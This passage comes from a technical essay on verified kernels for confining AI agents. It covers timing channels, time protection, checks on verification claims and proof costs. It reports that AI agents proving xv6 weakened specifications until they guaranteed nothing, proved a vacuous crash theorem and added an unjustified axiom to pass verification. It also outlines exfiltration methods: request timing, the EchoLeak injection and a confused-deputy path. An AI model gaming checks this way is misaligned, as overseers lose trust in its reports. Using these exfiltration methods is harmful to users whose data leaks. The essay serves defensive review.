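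This example needs a hostile program at both ends, but the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that code that isn't hostile can act as the sender. Suppose a kernel receives a number i from the agent and checks that i is within a list before reading item i. While the processor waits for the result of the check, it predicts that the check will succeed and starts executing the instructions that follow. If i is too large, the processor may read a secret byte beyond the end of the list and use it to choose which entry of a table to load next. When the check fails, the processor discards this work, but the table entry stays in the cache. The agent can identify the entry by timing its own memory accesses. A proof of functional correctness for this kernel would still hold, because the discarded steps don't change the memory and registers that the specification describes.

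Jang and colleagues assume that Quark's sandbox prevents compromised tabs from communicating through covert channels. This is a strong assumption, because the sandbox uses chroot, which limits the files a process can name but doesn't stop processes from communicating through shared caches.

### How time protection works

Time protection is an operating system's defence against leaks through the processor's hidden state. Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser proposed it in *Time Protection* (2018) and built it into an experimental version of seL4. When two domains share hardware, the kernel must either divide each piece between them or reset it when switching from one domain to the other.

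The kernel can divide the larger caches between domains by cache colouring. The physical address of data determines which part of such a cache can hold it, so the kernel gives each domain memory that maps to its own parts of the cache. The kernel's own code and data also occupy the cache, so each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, except for a small amount of data that the copies have to share.

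The smallest caches and the branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next, can't be divided in this way. The kernel has to clear them at every switch. However, clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain has changed more of its contents, so the delay itself could carry a message. The kernel therefore waits for a fixed time. If clearing takes c(s) when the hardware is in state s, and the switch begins at time t, the next domain starts at

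t + W, where W ≥ c(s) for every state s.

The starting time then reveals nothing about s.

Ge and colleagues found this largely effective, but the x86 and Arm processors they tested had no instruction for clearing some of the hidden state, so software could not close every channel. Wistoff and colleagues designed a RISC-V instruction, fence.t, that clears the vulnerable state inside a core and enforces the fixed delay (*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, 2022). According to Buckley and colleagues, it closed all the known channels of this kind on the processor that implemented it and added 0.4% to the silicon.

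### How far the proof has got

seL4's developers once thought it infeasible to prove the absence of timing channels. One difficulty is that manufacturers do not publish exactly how a processor reorders memory accesses or chooses what to remove from a cache, so a proof can't follow the real sequence of accesses. Buckley and colleagues replace the sequence with a set containing every address that the kernel might touch while serving domain d. The condition to prove is

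touched(d) ⊆ partition(d).

The set may include extra addresses, as long as they are within the partition. The theorem covers every possible sequence of reads, writes and cache flushes on those addresses. It shows that a system meeting the condition has time protection, provided the hardware also meets a list of requirements. This turns a question about time into one about memory, which the existing seL4 proofs can handle much better.

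Fitting the theorem to seL4 has been slow. In the first attempt, the specification kept a running record of the addresses touched. The record changed in more than 125 places where many existing proofs relied on nothing changing. The team would still have had to repair more than 685 failures in the proofs about the abstract specification alone (Sison 2026, *Where are we with Time Protection?*). The team now uses a fixed set of addresses for each domain and an invariant that the kernel's references never lead outside that set. In September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was in progress. A 2025 thesis at Trustworthy Systems demonstrated a method for the C code on a small part of the kernel.

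Even the finished proof would assume one core and cover only domains that never communicate. It would not apply to the developer's agent, which has to send requests to the mediating kernel. Communication is difficult because even reading shared memory changes a cache. If the agent only reads a buffer that the kernel writes, the kernel's next access to the buffer may be slower, which reveals to the kernel which parts the agent has read. Copying the data between separate buffers during the switch avoids this leak but adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. The group is now working with a RISC-V design whose large cache it can divide flexibly and clear one part at a time. According to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, a company called PlanV will verify the hardware behind fence.t.

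The developer can protect the signing key without waiting for this work by using a separate signing device. The device shares no cache with the agent, and Parfait's proof covers the timing of its replies. Time protection deals with leaks through shared hardware, so it would not cover replies whose timing varies because the signing code takes longer for some keys.

It also has no effect on what the agent sends out. An agent that has read a confidential file can encode the contents in the timing of its permitted requests. If the package server's operator can distinguish ten possible moments for each request, each request carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If the mediating kernel released requests only at fixed ticks, the presence or absence of a request at each tick would still carry one bit. A longer interval between ticks would reduce the leak but slow the agent down.

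### Whether a smaller base is safer

If two trusted components are equally well made and do the same job, the shorter one probably has fewer faults, and people can review it more thoroughly. But counting trusted lines is a poor way to compare whole systems. Quark's security properties are short to state, partly because the operating system handles files and network connections for it. The properties of xv6 take far longer to state, but it has no operating system beneath it.

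Moving code out of a kernel makes the kernel smaller but does not necessarily reduce what users must trust. seL4 runs its drivers as ordinary programs, but if a driver controls a device that can write to any memory address, a fault in that driver can still invalidate the kernel's proof.

Adding to the trusted base sometimes makes a system more secure. An IOMMU and fence.t both add hardware that has to work correctly, but they also remove ways to attack the system.

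How easily an attacker can reach each item matters more. An agent that runs directly on Linux can make any system calls, in any order, until one triggers a flaw. It normally can't send anything to Rocq, which finished checking the proofs before the agent started. Removing Linux from the trusted base therefore helps the developer much more than shortening the proof checker. But if AI agents write the kernel's proofs, they supply the checker's input and might look for a flaw in it, so a second, independent checker is a sensible precaution.

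## Checking a claim that a kernel is verified

A kernel's list of trusted parts can be long, and some parts fail far more often than others. Two studies of verified systems and the xv6 project's account of its own mistakes give some idea of where faults occur, and suggest checks that a reader can apply to any claim of verification.

### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several servers. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and running the systems under bad conditions, such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes, and found 16 bugs.

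| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols that keep the servers consistent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The proofs covered the protocols, and the team found no protocol bugs even though it searched for them specifically. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked.

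The "shim layer" in this study is the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. (In Quark, "shim" means the verified kernel itself.) Most of the shim bugs made servers crash or hang, but some were more serious. Verdi separated commands with newlines but let clients put newlines inside a command, so a client could hide a second command in one request. It also discarded its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A similar mistake in the kernel that signs three payments could erase the saved counter, letting the agent obtain three more signatures. The proof would still be correct, because it assumes that the counter survives restarts.

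Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could make the tools approve an incorrect program. The specification bugs were harder to notice. In Chapar, a test program was supposed to check that anyone who could read a post could also find its photo. It checked for the post again instead, so the check could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that detects duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that applications could remove duplicates themselves, but a user could still have wrongly assumed that the proof covered duplicates.

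Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained similar results for compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If they differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified it. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

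The verified compiler CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end, which prepares programs for the verified part. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the rule that a certain number in an instruction must fit into 16 bits. The proof was correct for the model, but the compiler could produce instructions that no real PowerPC processor has.

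Csmith found bugs in the middle stage, where most optimisation happens, of every compiler tested except CompCert. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the development version in about six years of processor time. This result does not cover floating-point arithmetic, strings or the other features that Csmith did not generate.

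In both studies the verified code held up very well, and most of the bugs were in the parts next to it. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the parts containing the bugs they found typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what a user had to trust. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with the corresponding parts of a kernel. However, the studies are small and fairly old, and Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware.

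### Mistakes in the xv6 project

People wrote the proofs in those studies. For xv6, AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of Rocq, far more than the two researchers could read. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes several mistakes the agents made and how the researchers found out about them.

The most serious one concerned crash safety, the property that files remain consistent if the power fails. Let d₀ be the disk image that comes with a newly built xv6. The theorem should have been:

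for every disk d that a crash can leave behind, restarting from d gives a consistent file system.

The agents had instead proved this only for d = d₀, which assumes that the machine has a fresh disk every time it restarts. Rocq accepted the proof because the statement was true, but the theorem didn't cover recovery from a crash, so a kernel whose recovery code destroyed the user's files could have satisfied it.

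Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the problem almost by accident when, near the end of the work, they asked an agent to confirm that all the smaller projects were complete and to archive their documents. The agent replied that crash safety was not complete. The design document for crash safety already listed the theorem as vacuous, but among many other details, and the researchers had not read the whole list. In the finished proof, the disk keeps its contents when the power goes off, and the theorem covers any number of restarts.

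Another mistake involved ialloc, the function that finds a free inode (the record a file system keeps for each file). The proof had to show that no other process could interfere with the new inode while ialloc briefly held no lock. This was false because another function, iput, could mark an inode as free too early. The agent did not notice the bug and first changed ialloc to hold its lock for longer, which would have made the theorem about a different kernel. The researchers caught this because the agent could not upload changes to the official xv6 code. In another attempt, the agent added an axiom called create_fresh_ty to get past the problem. The axiom was exposed by an automatic job that rebuilds the proofs and lists the axioms behind the main theorem.

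Early in the project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents also sometimes rewrote the specification to make the proof easier, even to the point where the specification guaranteed nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put specifications and proofs in separate files and told agents which files they could edit. The main theorem gave further protection, because it would no longer follow if an agent had weakened a specification it needed.

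Two errors were in the processor model, which came from outside the project. A RISC-V processor can mark a page-table entry to record that a program has used the page. The official model set this mark without checking that the entry was still valid. If one core had just deleted an entry, another core could restore it, along with access to memory that the kernel had taken away. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered this when they could not finish their page-table proof. The model's developers agreed that it was a bug.

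The other error was in the tool that translates the model into Lean. In the original language, evaluating "A and B" stops if A is false. The Lean version evaluated B anyway and applied any changes B made to the machine's state. An agent found the error while converting the proofs from Rocq to Lean, and the researchers corrected the tool.

A failed proof can reveal that a model allows too much, as happened with the page-table error, but it is much less likely to reveal that a model allows too little, because leaving out awkward behaviour makes a proof easier. For example, the disk model completed requests strictly in order, and the researchers found this mistake only when they compared the model with QEMU.

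### How to check a claim

These cases suggest seven checks, which the payment kernel can illustrate. The claim to check is that the kernel releases at most three signatures, all for payees on the approved list.

The first step is to read the main theorem and the definitions it uses, and try to think of a bad kernel that would satisfy it. Suppose the model sets the signature counter to 0 at every restart. One could then prove only that the kernel releases at most three signatures between restarts, but in a proof assistant this might look almost the same as the intended theorem. Only careful reading is likely to catch such a mistake, so a short theorem is valuable even if its proof is very long.

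The next step is to list the axioms behind that theorem. The person relying on the proof should run the command that lists them on the finished version, because an earlier list would omit any axiom an agent has added since. For xv6, the command takes 17 minutes. It does not list assumptions in the theorem's own statement, so it would not have revealed the assumption of a fresh disk.

It must also be possible for all the assumptions to be true at once. Suppose one assumption is that the counter keeps its value when the kernel restarts, and another is that all the kernel's variables are 0 after a restart. Once the kernel has signed a payment and restarted, the counter would have to be both 1 and 0. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so one could prove that the kernel is secure whatever its code does.

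The best way to rule out contradictory assumptions is to construct an example that satisfies all of them. The xv6 theorem requires such an example because its proof must establish all the kernel's invariants from the actual bytes of the kernel and the disk. The code for debugging messages and the code for users' output once had separate valid proofs, each of which assumed that its code had sole control of the same device. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the contradiction when they tried to combine the proofs, and it reflected a real bug. Running the system also helps. The xv6 theorems do not guarantee any output, but typing "echo hello world" shows that the kernel responds.

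The next check is to try to prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1 or "the payment kernel never releases more than two signatures". If the tool accepts the proof, either the assumptions contradict each other or the tool is faulty. AI agents make this easy. Kaashoek and Zeldovich often gave agents rough specifications that they expected to be unprovable, to learn where the proof would fail. An agent's failure to prove 0 = 1 is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent, and constructing an example that satisfies them all is much stronger evidence.

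A reviewer can also break the code on purpose and check that verification fails. In the payment kernel, the reviewer could remove the check on the payee, allow a fourth signature, or release the signature before saving the counter. If verification still succeeds after the last change, the theorem probably doesn't cover power failures. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically by altering conditions, blocking updates and deleting statements. A change that passes verification may be harmless, affecting only speed or something the specification deliberately leaves open, but someone should be able to explain why it passed.

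Code outside the proof needs ordinary tests. For the payment kernel, these tests would include sending half a request, sending the same request twice and cutting the power while the kernel saves its counter. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, then designed testing tools that could detect 13 of them. That figure somewhat overstates how well the tools work, because the researchers already knew about the bugs.

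Finally, the verified version has to be the one in use. The xv6 theorem is about particular bytes, so a user can compare them directly with the kernel on the machine. The verified version of xv6 is on a separate branch. It lacks a debugging feature that lists running processes, and it prints debugging messages differently. A student who changes one line for an assignment no longer has a verified kernel. If a proof is about C code, the user has to compare the source version, build options and processor type with those the proof covers.

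### seL4 on 64-bit Arm

In August 2026 Proofcraft announced that the security proofs for seL4 were complete on 64-bit Arm. Suppose a vendor cites this announcement to support its claim that its product for confining agents is "built on a formally verified kernel".

The theorems behind the announcement are strong, and the seL4 project publishes their assumptions, so a reviewer does not have to work them out. For a product that protects secrets, the main limitation is that the proofs do not cover timing channels.

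The configuration needs a separate check, because the theorems hold even if the vendor gives the agent a capability to the wrong memory. A verified set-up program would help, but in August Proofcraft had only started the proof of system initialisation for 64-bit Arm. The announcement also covers only the implementation code, so the vendor should either identify a proof that covers the compiled kernel or list the compiler as trusted.

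A claim like this could most easily fail the version check. If the product uses the mixed-criticality version of seL4 to guarantee processor time to important programs, the proof so far covers only RISC-V. The completed proofs also don't cover products that use several processor cores. Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, but in April it said the proofs for this were still in progress. The announcement about confidentiality doesn't specify a release, so a customer should ask for the exact source version and build options.

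A customer learns very little from the phrase "built on seL4" alone. If the vendor uses the standard version on one core and can answer these questions, the evidence supports a strong claim about the kernel, but no claim about the product's file server or signing service, which need their own proofs.

### An agent sandbox with billions of checked states

InferNode's *Formally verified. Not just claimed* makes a broader claim for an operating system that confines AI agents. Each agent has a namespace, which contains only the files and services that the user has attached, or "mounted", for it. An agent that asks for the user's SSH keys is told that the path does not exist. This sensible design resembles the use of capabilities. According to InferNode, three verification tools confirm that isolation holds for every possible sequence of operations, with billions of states checked and no violations.

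Billions of states may sound like a lot, but a very small model can have that many. Suppose a model has three namespaces with five mount points each, and every mount point is either empty or holds one of three resources. The number of possible arrangements is

4¹⁵ = 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion.

A fourth namespace would raise the number of states to over a trillion. A tool that visits states one by one can finish only if someone limits the size of the model, and the result applies only within those limits. Checking small models is still worthwhile because it exposes many design errors, but a bug that needs four agents would not appear in a model with three. InferNode gives the number of states but not the limits.

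The main property is that a resource mounted after a namespace has been copied cannot appear in the copy unless the copy's owner explicitly mounts it. An attacker who controls the agent would try to mount such resources, so the property protects the user only if something else prevents the agent from mounting resources that the user has not granted. One of the other ten invariants may cover this, but InferNode describes only the main one in words.

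TLA+ checks an abstract model, SPIN checks a model of concurrent access, and CBMC checks 113 assertions in the C code. InferNode doesn't mention a refinement proof that connects the models to the code, so the code could contain mistakes that the models don't. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, similarly argues that code for Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, even if they started from a verified design.

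CBMC's results are the most relevant because they are about the code itself. InferNode reports that the assertions cover array bounds, integer arithmetic and isolation. The number of assertions means little unless a reviewer knows what each one checks, since Chapar's useless check would also count as an assertion with no failures. CBMC follows loops for only a limited number of repetitions, so a reviewer should check whether the limits are high enough for the real kernel. InferNode runs CBMC automatically on every change to the code, which helps keep the results matched to the current version.

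This evidence supports the claims that InferNode's design passed an exhaustive check within certain limits and that its C code passed 113 specific checks. That is more than most agent sandboxes offer. It does not justify calling the isolation "formally proven correct", and it is much weaker than seL4's theorem, which covers every behaviour of the C code under published assumptions. InferNode's models, test code and scripts are reportedly open source, so a reviewer could look up the limits and read the assertions. The reviewer could also delete the check that keeps one agent's mounts out of another's namespace and run CBMC again. If all 113 assertions still passed, none of them would be testing that part of the isolation.

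## Estimating the cost

A proof like seL4's takes far more work than the bounded checks that InferNode ran, but it is hard to tell from published figures how much more. Some figures cover only the proof, while others also include work on the kernel or the tools, and few include the work of keeping the proof up to date. Anyone planning a verified kernel should make separate estimates of the work needed to write the specification, to prove the code for the first time, and to repair the proof after changes, and of what would be lost by leaving out features that make the proof too hard.

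### What seL4 cost

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the most detailed account of the effort behind seL4.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof for faster message passing | 0.4 |
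| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proof about the compiled binary | 2 |
| Model of how capabilities are distributed, with its proof | 2 |

Published totals for seL4 differ because they count different parts of the work. The correctness proof, including its specifications and tools, took 20.5 person-years, and adding the kernel brings the total to 22.7. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25, which includes documentation. Jang and colleagues cite "over 13", which probably covers the kernel and the proofs specific to seL4 but not the general tools. All the parts together come to about 31 person-years.

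The most useful figure for a new project excludes the work of building the tools, which now exist. Klein and colleagues estimated that a kernel similar to seL4 would take eight person-years, two for the kernel and six for the proof. They put the cost at $127 per line of code, compared with $362 for seL4.

The table understates the effort spent on the specification, because the team was still working it out during the proof. The abstract specification took four months, less than 2% of the effort for the correctness proof. But the first stage of that proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable model below it. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

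The effort needed to add a security property varies widely. Integrity took 7.4 person-months because the team could prove it about the abstract specification and rely on the existing correctness proof for the code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, including 18.5 spent removing choices from the specification that could have hidden a leak and then repairing the correctness proof to match. A developer who wants a mediating kernel to protect confidentiality should therefore estimate that work separately from access control.

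### Lines of proof per line of code

People often compare verification projects by dividing the length of the proof by the length of the code. Quark has 4,383 lines of proof for 859 lines of kernel code, or about 5 to 1. For xv6, AI agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of code, or about 190 to 1. That ratio excludes another 331,166 lines of Rocq that tools generated, which bring the total to about 1.6 million.

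A second project from 2026 also used agents to prove a program correct at the level of machine code. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Agents wrote the engine and proved that it never crashes, whatever program it receives.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Ratio | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
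| Quark | 859 | 4,383 | 5 | Six person-months for the whole browser |
| seL4 in 2009 | 7,500 | 200,000 | 27 | 20.5 person-years for the proof |
| SafeJIT | 6,500 | 485,000 | 75 | One researcher for four weeks |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,266,274 | 190 | Two researchers over 102 days |

These ratios do not measure how hard each project was. Quark's proof takes the behaviour of files and sockets as given, while the xv6 proof must cover every instruction and device.

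Proofs about compiled code tend to be long. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports 15,221 lines of Lean for a 3,124-byte Ethereum contract, or about five lines per byte. The xv6 kernel compiles to about six bytes per line of source, so the same ratio would mean about 30 lines of proof per line of source.

The projects also count different things. The xv6 total includes 265,349 lines that are not specific to xv6, such as the rules for RISC-V instructions, and 263,801 about user programs. The lines about the kernel alone give a ratio of 109. Quark's count leaves out the library it uses for reasoning about programs with side effects. Its code is also in Coq, and the ratio would be 14 if measured against the equivalent kernel that Jang and colleagues wrote in 305 lines of Python.

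Proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in length, and using the shorter Lean version of the xv6 proof would halve the ratio. The Rocq version is longer partly because its agents often spelled out each step instead of calling a general search procedure, which lengthens the proof but makes it quicker to check. People would find such proofs tedious to write, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich never had to read most of them.

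The ratio is useful mainly within one method, where a team that has verified one kernel can use its own ratio to estimate the next. The time people spent is a better basis for comparing methods. The two xv6 researchers spent 102 days, or about seven person-months if both worked full time. Quark took six person-months, but the xv6 kernel is nearly eight times as long and its theorem is much more detailed. The xv6 figure doesn't include the researchers' earlier experience. Kaashoek is one of the developers of xv6, and both had worked on verified systems for years.

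### What agents changed in the xv6 project

Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran up to eight Claude Code sessions at once, each with its own copy of the project. Each agent edited the proof files, ran Rocq to check them, and merged its changes with those of the others. The surviving records show 492 sessions, which started 2,765 sub-agents for narrower tasks. Stronger models planned large changes, and cheaper ones carried out the individual proofs.

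The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many just asked an agent to finish the proof for a particular function. Agents were good at the rest of the proof once the function had a clear specification and the researchers had settled which parts of the proof owned the shared data.

The agents were much worse at choosing abstractions. Their first file system specifications described the exact contents of disk blocks, so every proof had to deal with individual bytes. The specifications became long and fragile, and the agents could not finish. They completed the proofs after the researchers made them introduce inodes, directories and a file system tree as abstractions.

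When the researchers did not fully understand a problem, an agent could keep adding lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to a proof. For the theorem about arbitrary user programs, for example, the agent began to list every instruction a program might run and everything its memory might contain. Whenever an agent got stuck like this, the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts.

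Concurrency also needed human direction, although agents could help each other with it. One agent spent about two days revising a design for the disk cache under a more realistic model of shared memory. A second agent reviewed the failed attempts and found basic flaws, and a third found more. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours. Some of the agents' apparent limits seem to have come from working alone.

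Changing an existing specification remained slow because other proofs depended on it. To prove the theorem about console output, the researchers had to strengthen the system-call specifications many times. Each round took about an hour and often revealed only one new problem. Agents were also better at writing new proofs than at reorganising old ones, where they tended to revert to the previous design.

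The researchers' work was mostly design. They wrote 160,091 words of prompts, about three times the length of their paper, and used the long ones mostly to tell an agent which abstraction to use or to reject one it had proposed.

SafeJIT supports the claim that agents have made long proofs practical. Its first version took about ten working days, and Ebner says that a proof 75 times the size of the code would be too much work for people. But the project reused parts of the xv6 work, and its theorem does not require the engine to compute correct answers. An equally weak theorem about a mediating kernel would hold even if the kernel granted every request, as long as it did not crash.

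A controlled test of proof repair had more modest results. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave language models 12 broken Isabelle proofs to repair, three times under each of five arrangements. The models produced valid repairs in 138 of 180 runs. In six other runs, Isabelle accepted the result but the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. None of the six occurred when the model could edit only the body of the proof. Under that restriction, the models produced valid repairs in 29 of 36 runs, only slightly fewer than the 31 of 36 when they could edit the whole file.

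### Computing costs

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several large virtual machines. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, give a very different impression. They count about 70,000 proof goals in seL4's verification, and about 140,000 over its whole history, since the project has revised many of them. One existing proof agent costs an average of $12.60 per problem, which gives

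70,000 × $12.60 ≈ $0.9 million and 140,000 × $12.60 ≈ $1.8 million.

The estimate is likely too high. The $12.60 comes from benchmarks that include competition mathematics, and many of seL4's goals are probably much easier. An agent working on one kernel can also reuse what it has just learned, whereas it starts each benchmark problem afresh.

The $3,000 is probably too low for anyone who pays by use. The xv6 agents read 174.3 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and wrote 235 million. Nearly all the reading was of text that the provider had already stored from earlier requests, which is cheaper. Suppose a provider charges $0.50 per million stored tokens, $5 per million new ones and $25 per million written. The same work would then cost

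$86,000 + $12,500 + $5,900 ≈ $104,000.

That is still far less than the roughly $3 million that Klein and colleagues' price per line implies for seL4. Better tools may reduce the cost further. Xu and colleagues' agent, which edits a structured proof instead of a text file, cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than Amazon's Isabelle agent on problems that both solved.

### Upkeep

Because the xv6 proof is about the compiled kernel, every change to the source code meant repairing the proof. The project moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times. Of the 25 updates that could be measured, the median took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. Together they took 39.5 hours, under 2% of the agents' running time.

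The slowest update took 12.2 hours. The source code had gained a new check, so both a specification and the addresses had to change. Fixing the page-table bug in the processor model took another 10.9 hours. These times are short, but most of the updates were small changes to a kernel whose design stayed the same.

The seL4 project has more experience with large changes, all from before agents could do much of the work. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to design and write, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Adding a single-use capability for replying to a message affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions about capabilities that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The number of changed lines is therefore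 a poor guide to how much work a change takes.

The mixed-criticality version of seL4 is a current example of how long it can take to verify a new feature. Proofcraft calls it the largest new feature of seL4, with wide-ranging changes to the code and the system calls. The first correctness proof, so far only for RISC-V, took years and "considerable effort". For the standard version on 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft announced the correctness proof in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. These dates show elapsed time, not effort, but a customer who needs a new feature verified on a particular processor has to wait that long however much effort the proofs take.

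Verification also saves some maintenance. Klein and colleagues point out that a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a common reason to change code.

### Features and speed given up

Developers often simplify a kernel so that they can verify it. Quark handles one request at a time for this reason, and its design made pages load 24% more slowly. seL4 handles interrupts at only a few points during long operations. Klein and colleagues calculated that an interrupt might have to wait up to 481 microseconds, although the longest delay they observed was 95. They thought an unverified version could reduce that maximum to about 60. Handling interrupts at more points would have required new invariants that were difficult and laborious to prove.

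Verified kernels can also get optimisations later than unverified ones. seL4's verified path for sending a short message took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but each new optimisation has to be worth the effort of another proof.

The xv6 researchers fixed bugs and removed a debugging feature, but otherwise made the proof fit the existing code, even where a small code change would have made the proof easier. Agents made this practical. A team writing a new kernel should still keep it simple, because complicated designs take more time from the people who direct the agents.

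### An estimate for a 1,000-line mediator

Suppose a company wants a verified mediating kernel for coding agents, with about 1,000 lines of code. Scaling earlier projects by size gives wildly different answers. Quark suggests seven person-months, and the estimate for repeating seL4 suggests eleven. At xv6's rate the work would take one month, and at SafeJIT's less than a week. The low figures ignore fixed costs, since even a short kernel needs a threat model and a careful specification. It is better to estimate each part of the work under stated assumptions:

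- The kernel is new code and handles one request at a time.
- It has five or six kinds of request.
- The signing key is in a separate device.
- A confined helper downloads packages, and the kernel checks each file against a known checksum. The kernel therefore needs no verified code for encrypted connections.
- The kernel runs on an existing verified kernel whose system calls already have usable specifications.
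- The proof is about source code, so the team trusts the compiler.
- Two engineers use current agents, and at least one of them has verified software before.

The figures below are judgements based on the projects above, not measurements.

| Work | Low (person-weeks) | High (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing the specification | 3 | 8 |
| Writing the code and proving that it meets the specification | 2 | 8 |
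| Proving that one client's session cannot affect another's replies | 1 | 6 |
| Tests, deliberate faults and outside review | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 26 |

This is about two to six person-months. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, the first version would cost about $40,000 to $120,000. Computing would add only about $6,000 at the pay-by-use prices assumed above, even if the proof ran to 75,000 lines, as it would at SafeJIT's ratio.

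The cost of upkeep depends on which parts change. The theorem should hold for any list of packages and projects, so that editing a list never requires a new proof. Suppose the code itself changes ten times a year. Eight of the changes are small and take half a day each, mostly spent on review. The other two add a new kind of request and take one to three weeks each. Upkeep would then take about three to seven weeks a year and cost $14,000 to $32,000.

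Some assumptions matter much more than others. If the kernel has to accept a stop order while it is handling another request, the proof must cover concurrency, which could double its cost. If nobody has written usable specifications for the system calls the kernel relies on, the team must prove those calls correct or trust them. A team with no verification experience will probably exceed the high figure, because it will take longer to notice when an agent has stopped making progress.

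Whether this is worth paying depends on what the kernel protects. Suppose the verified version costs $100,000 more over three years than a well-tested unverified one, and a malicious signed release would cost the company $10 million. The proof pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a release by one percentage point over those years, since

$100,000 / $10,000,000 = 1%.

That is plausible for a company that gives the same kernel to thousands of developers and whose customers install its releases automatically. It is much less plausible for one developer with a small project, who would do better to keep the signing key on a separate device and approve each release by hand. It is also implausible if the agents run directly on Linux and can attack Linux without going through the mediating kernel. In that case the company should first spend the money on moving the agents into virtual machines.

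The company does not have to commit all the money at once. After about a month, the engineers should have a specification that someone outside the team can read and criticise. They can then ask agents to prove the code for one kind of request, preferably opening a file. If the proof is still growing after two weeks and does not seem close to finished, the design or the specification is probably wrong, and the company can simplify it or stop before spending the rest.

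## Deciding how far to rely on confinement

Suppose the kernel has been proved correct and every assumption behind the proof holds. Apart from covert channels, a capable and hostile agent, perhaps one that someone has hijacked, then has only the access that the policy gives it. It can still make damaging requests that the policy allows, get a more privileged program to act for it, or persuade a person to widen the policy.

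### Harmful requests that the policy allows

The kernel that signs three payments limits the number of payments and the payees, but not the amounts. If the account holds $900,000 and an approved supplier is working with the attacker, the agent can pay that supplier $300,000 three times without violating either of the kernel's invariants.

A budget B would limit the loss. Let m be the total of all amounts signed so far, starting at 0. The kernel refuses pay(p, a) if m + a > B, and otherwise saves m + a together with the counter before it signs. It must also refuse negative amounts, or the agent could request a payment of −$20,000 to make room for a larger one. By the same induction as before, every trace tr satisfies

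total signed in tr ≤ m ≤ B.

A hostile agent with a $20,000 budget can cost the company at most $20,000 through this key. No proof about the kernel can reduce that possible loss to zero, because the kernel can't distinguish payments for goods that arrived from payments for goods that didn't.

Data can also leak through permitted requests. In the EchoLeak attack, which Dongol analyses, an email instructed Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's own software then sent the data out when it fetched the image. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxes, mentions that data could leave Anthropic's products in a similar way, through an allowed address on the company's own servers.

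A more precise policy helps. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The group recommends tying each action to a particular user, resource and condition. A kernel can enforce such a rule if the request includes the reservation's owner and the kernel has a reliable record of who owns the reservation.

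### The confused deputy

Agents often pass their work to programs with more authority. Suppose the coding agent may write only inside /project. A packaging tool runs outside the virtual machine under the developer's account. It reads a list of files from /project/package.list, puts them into an archive and publishes it. The agent can use the tool to steal a password:

1. The agent adds the line "../secrets/password" to the list. The kernel allows this because the list is a project file.
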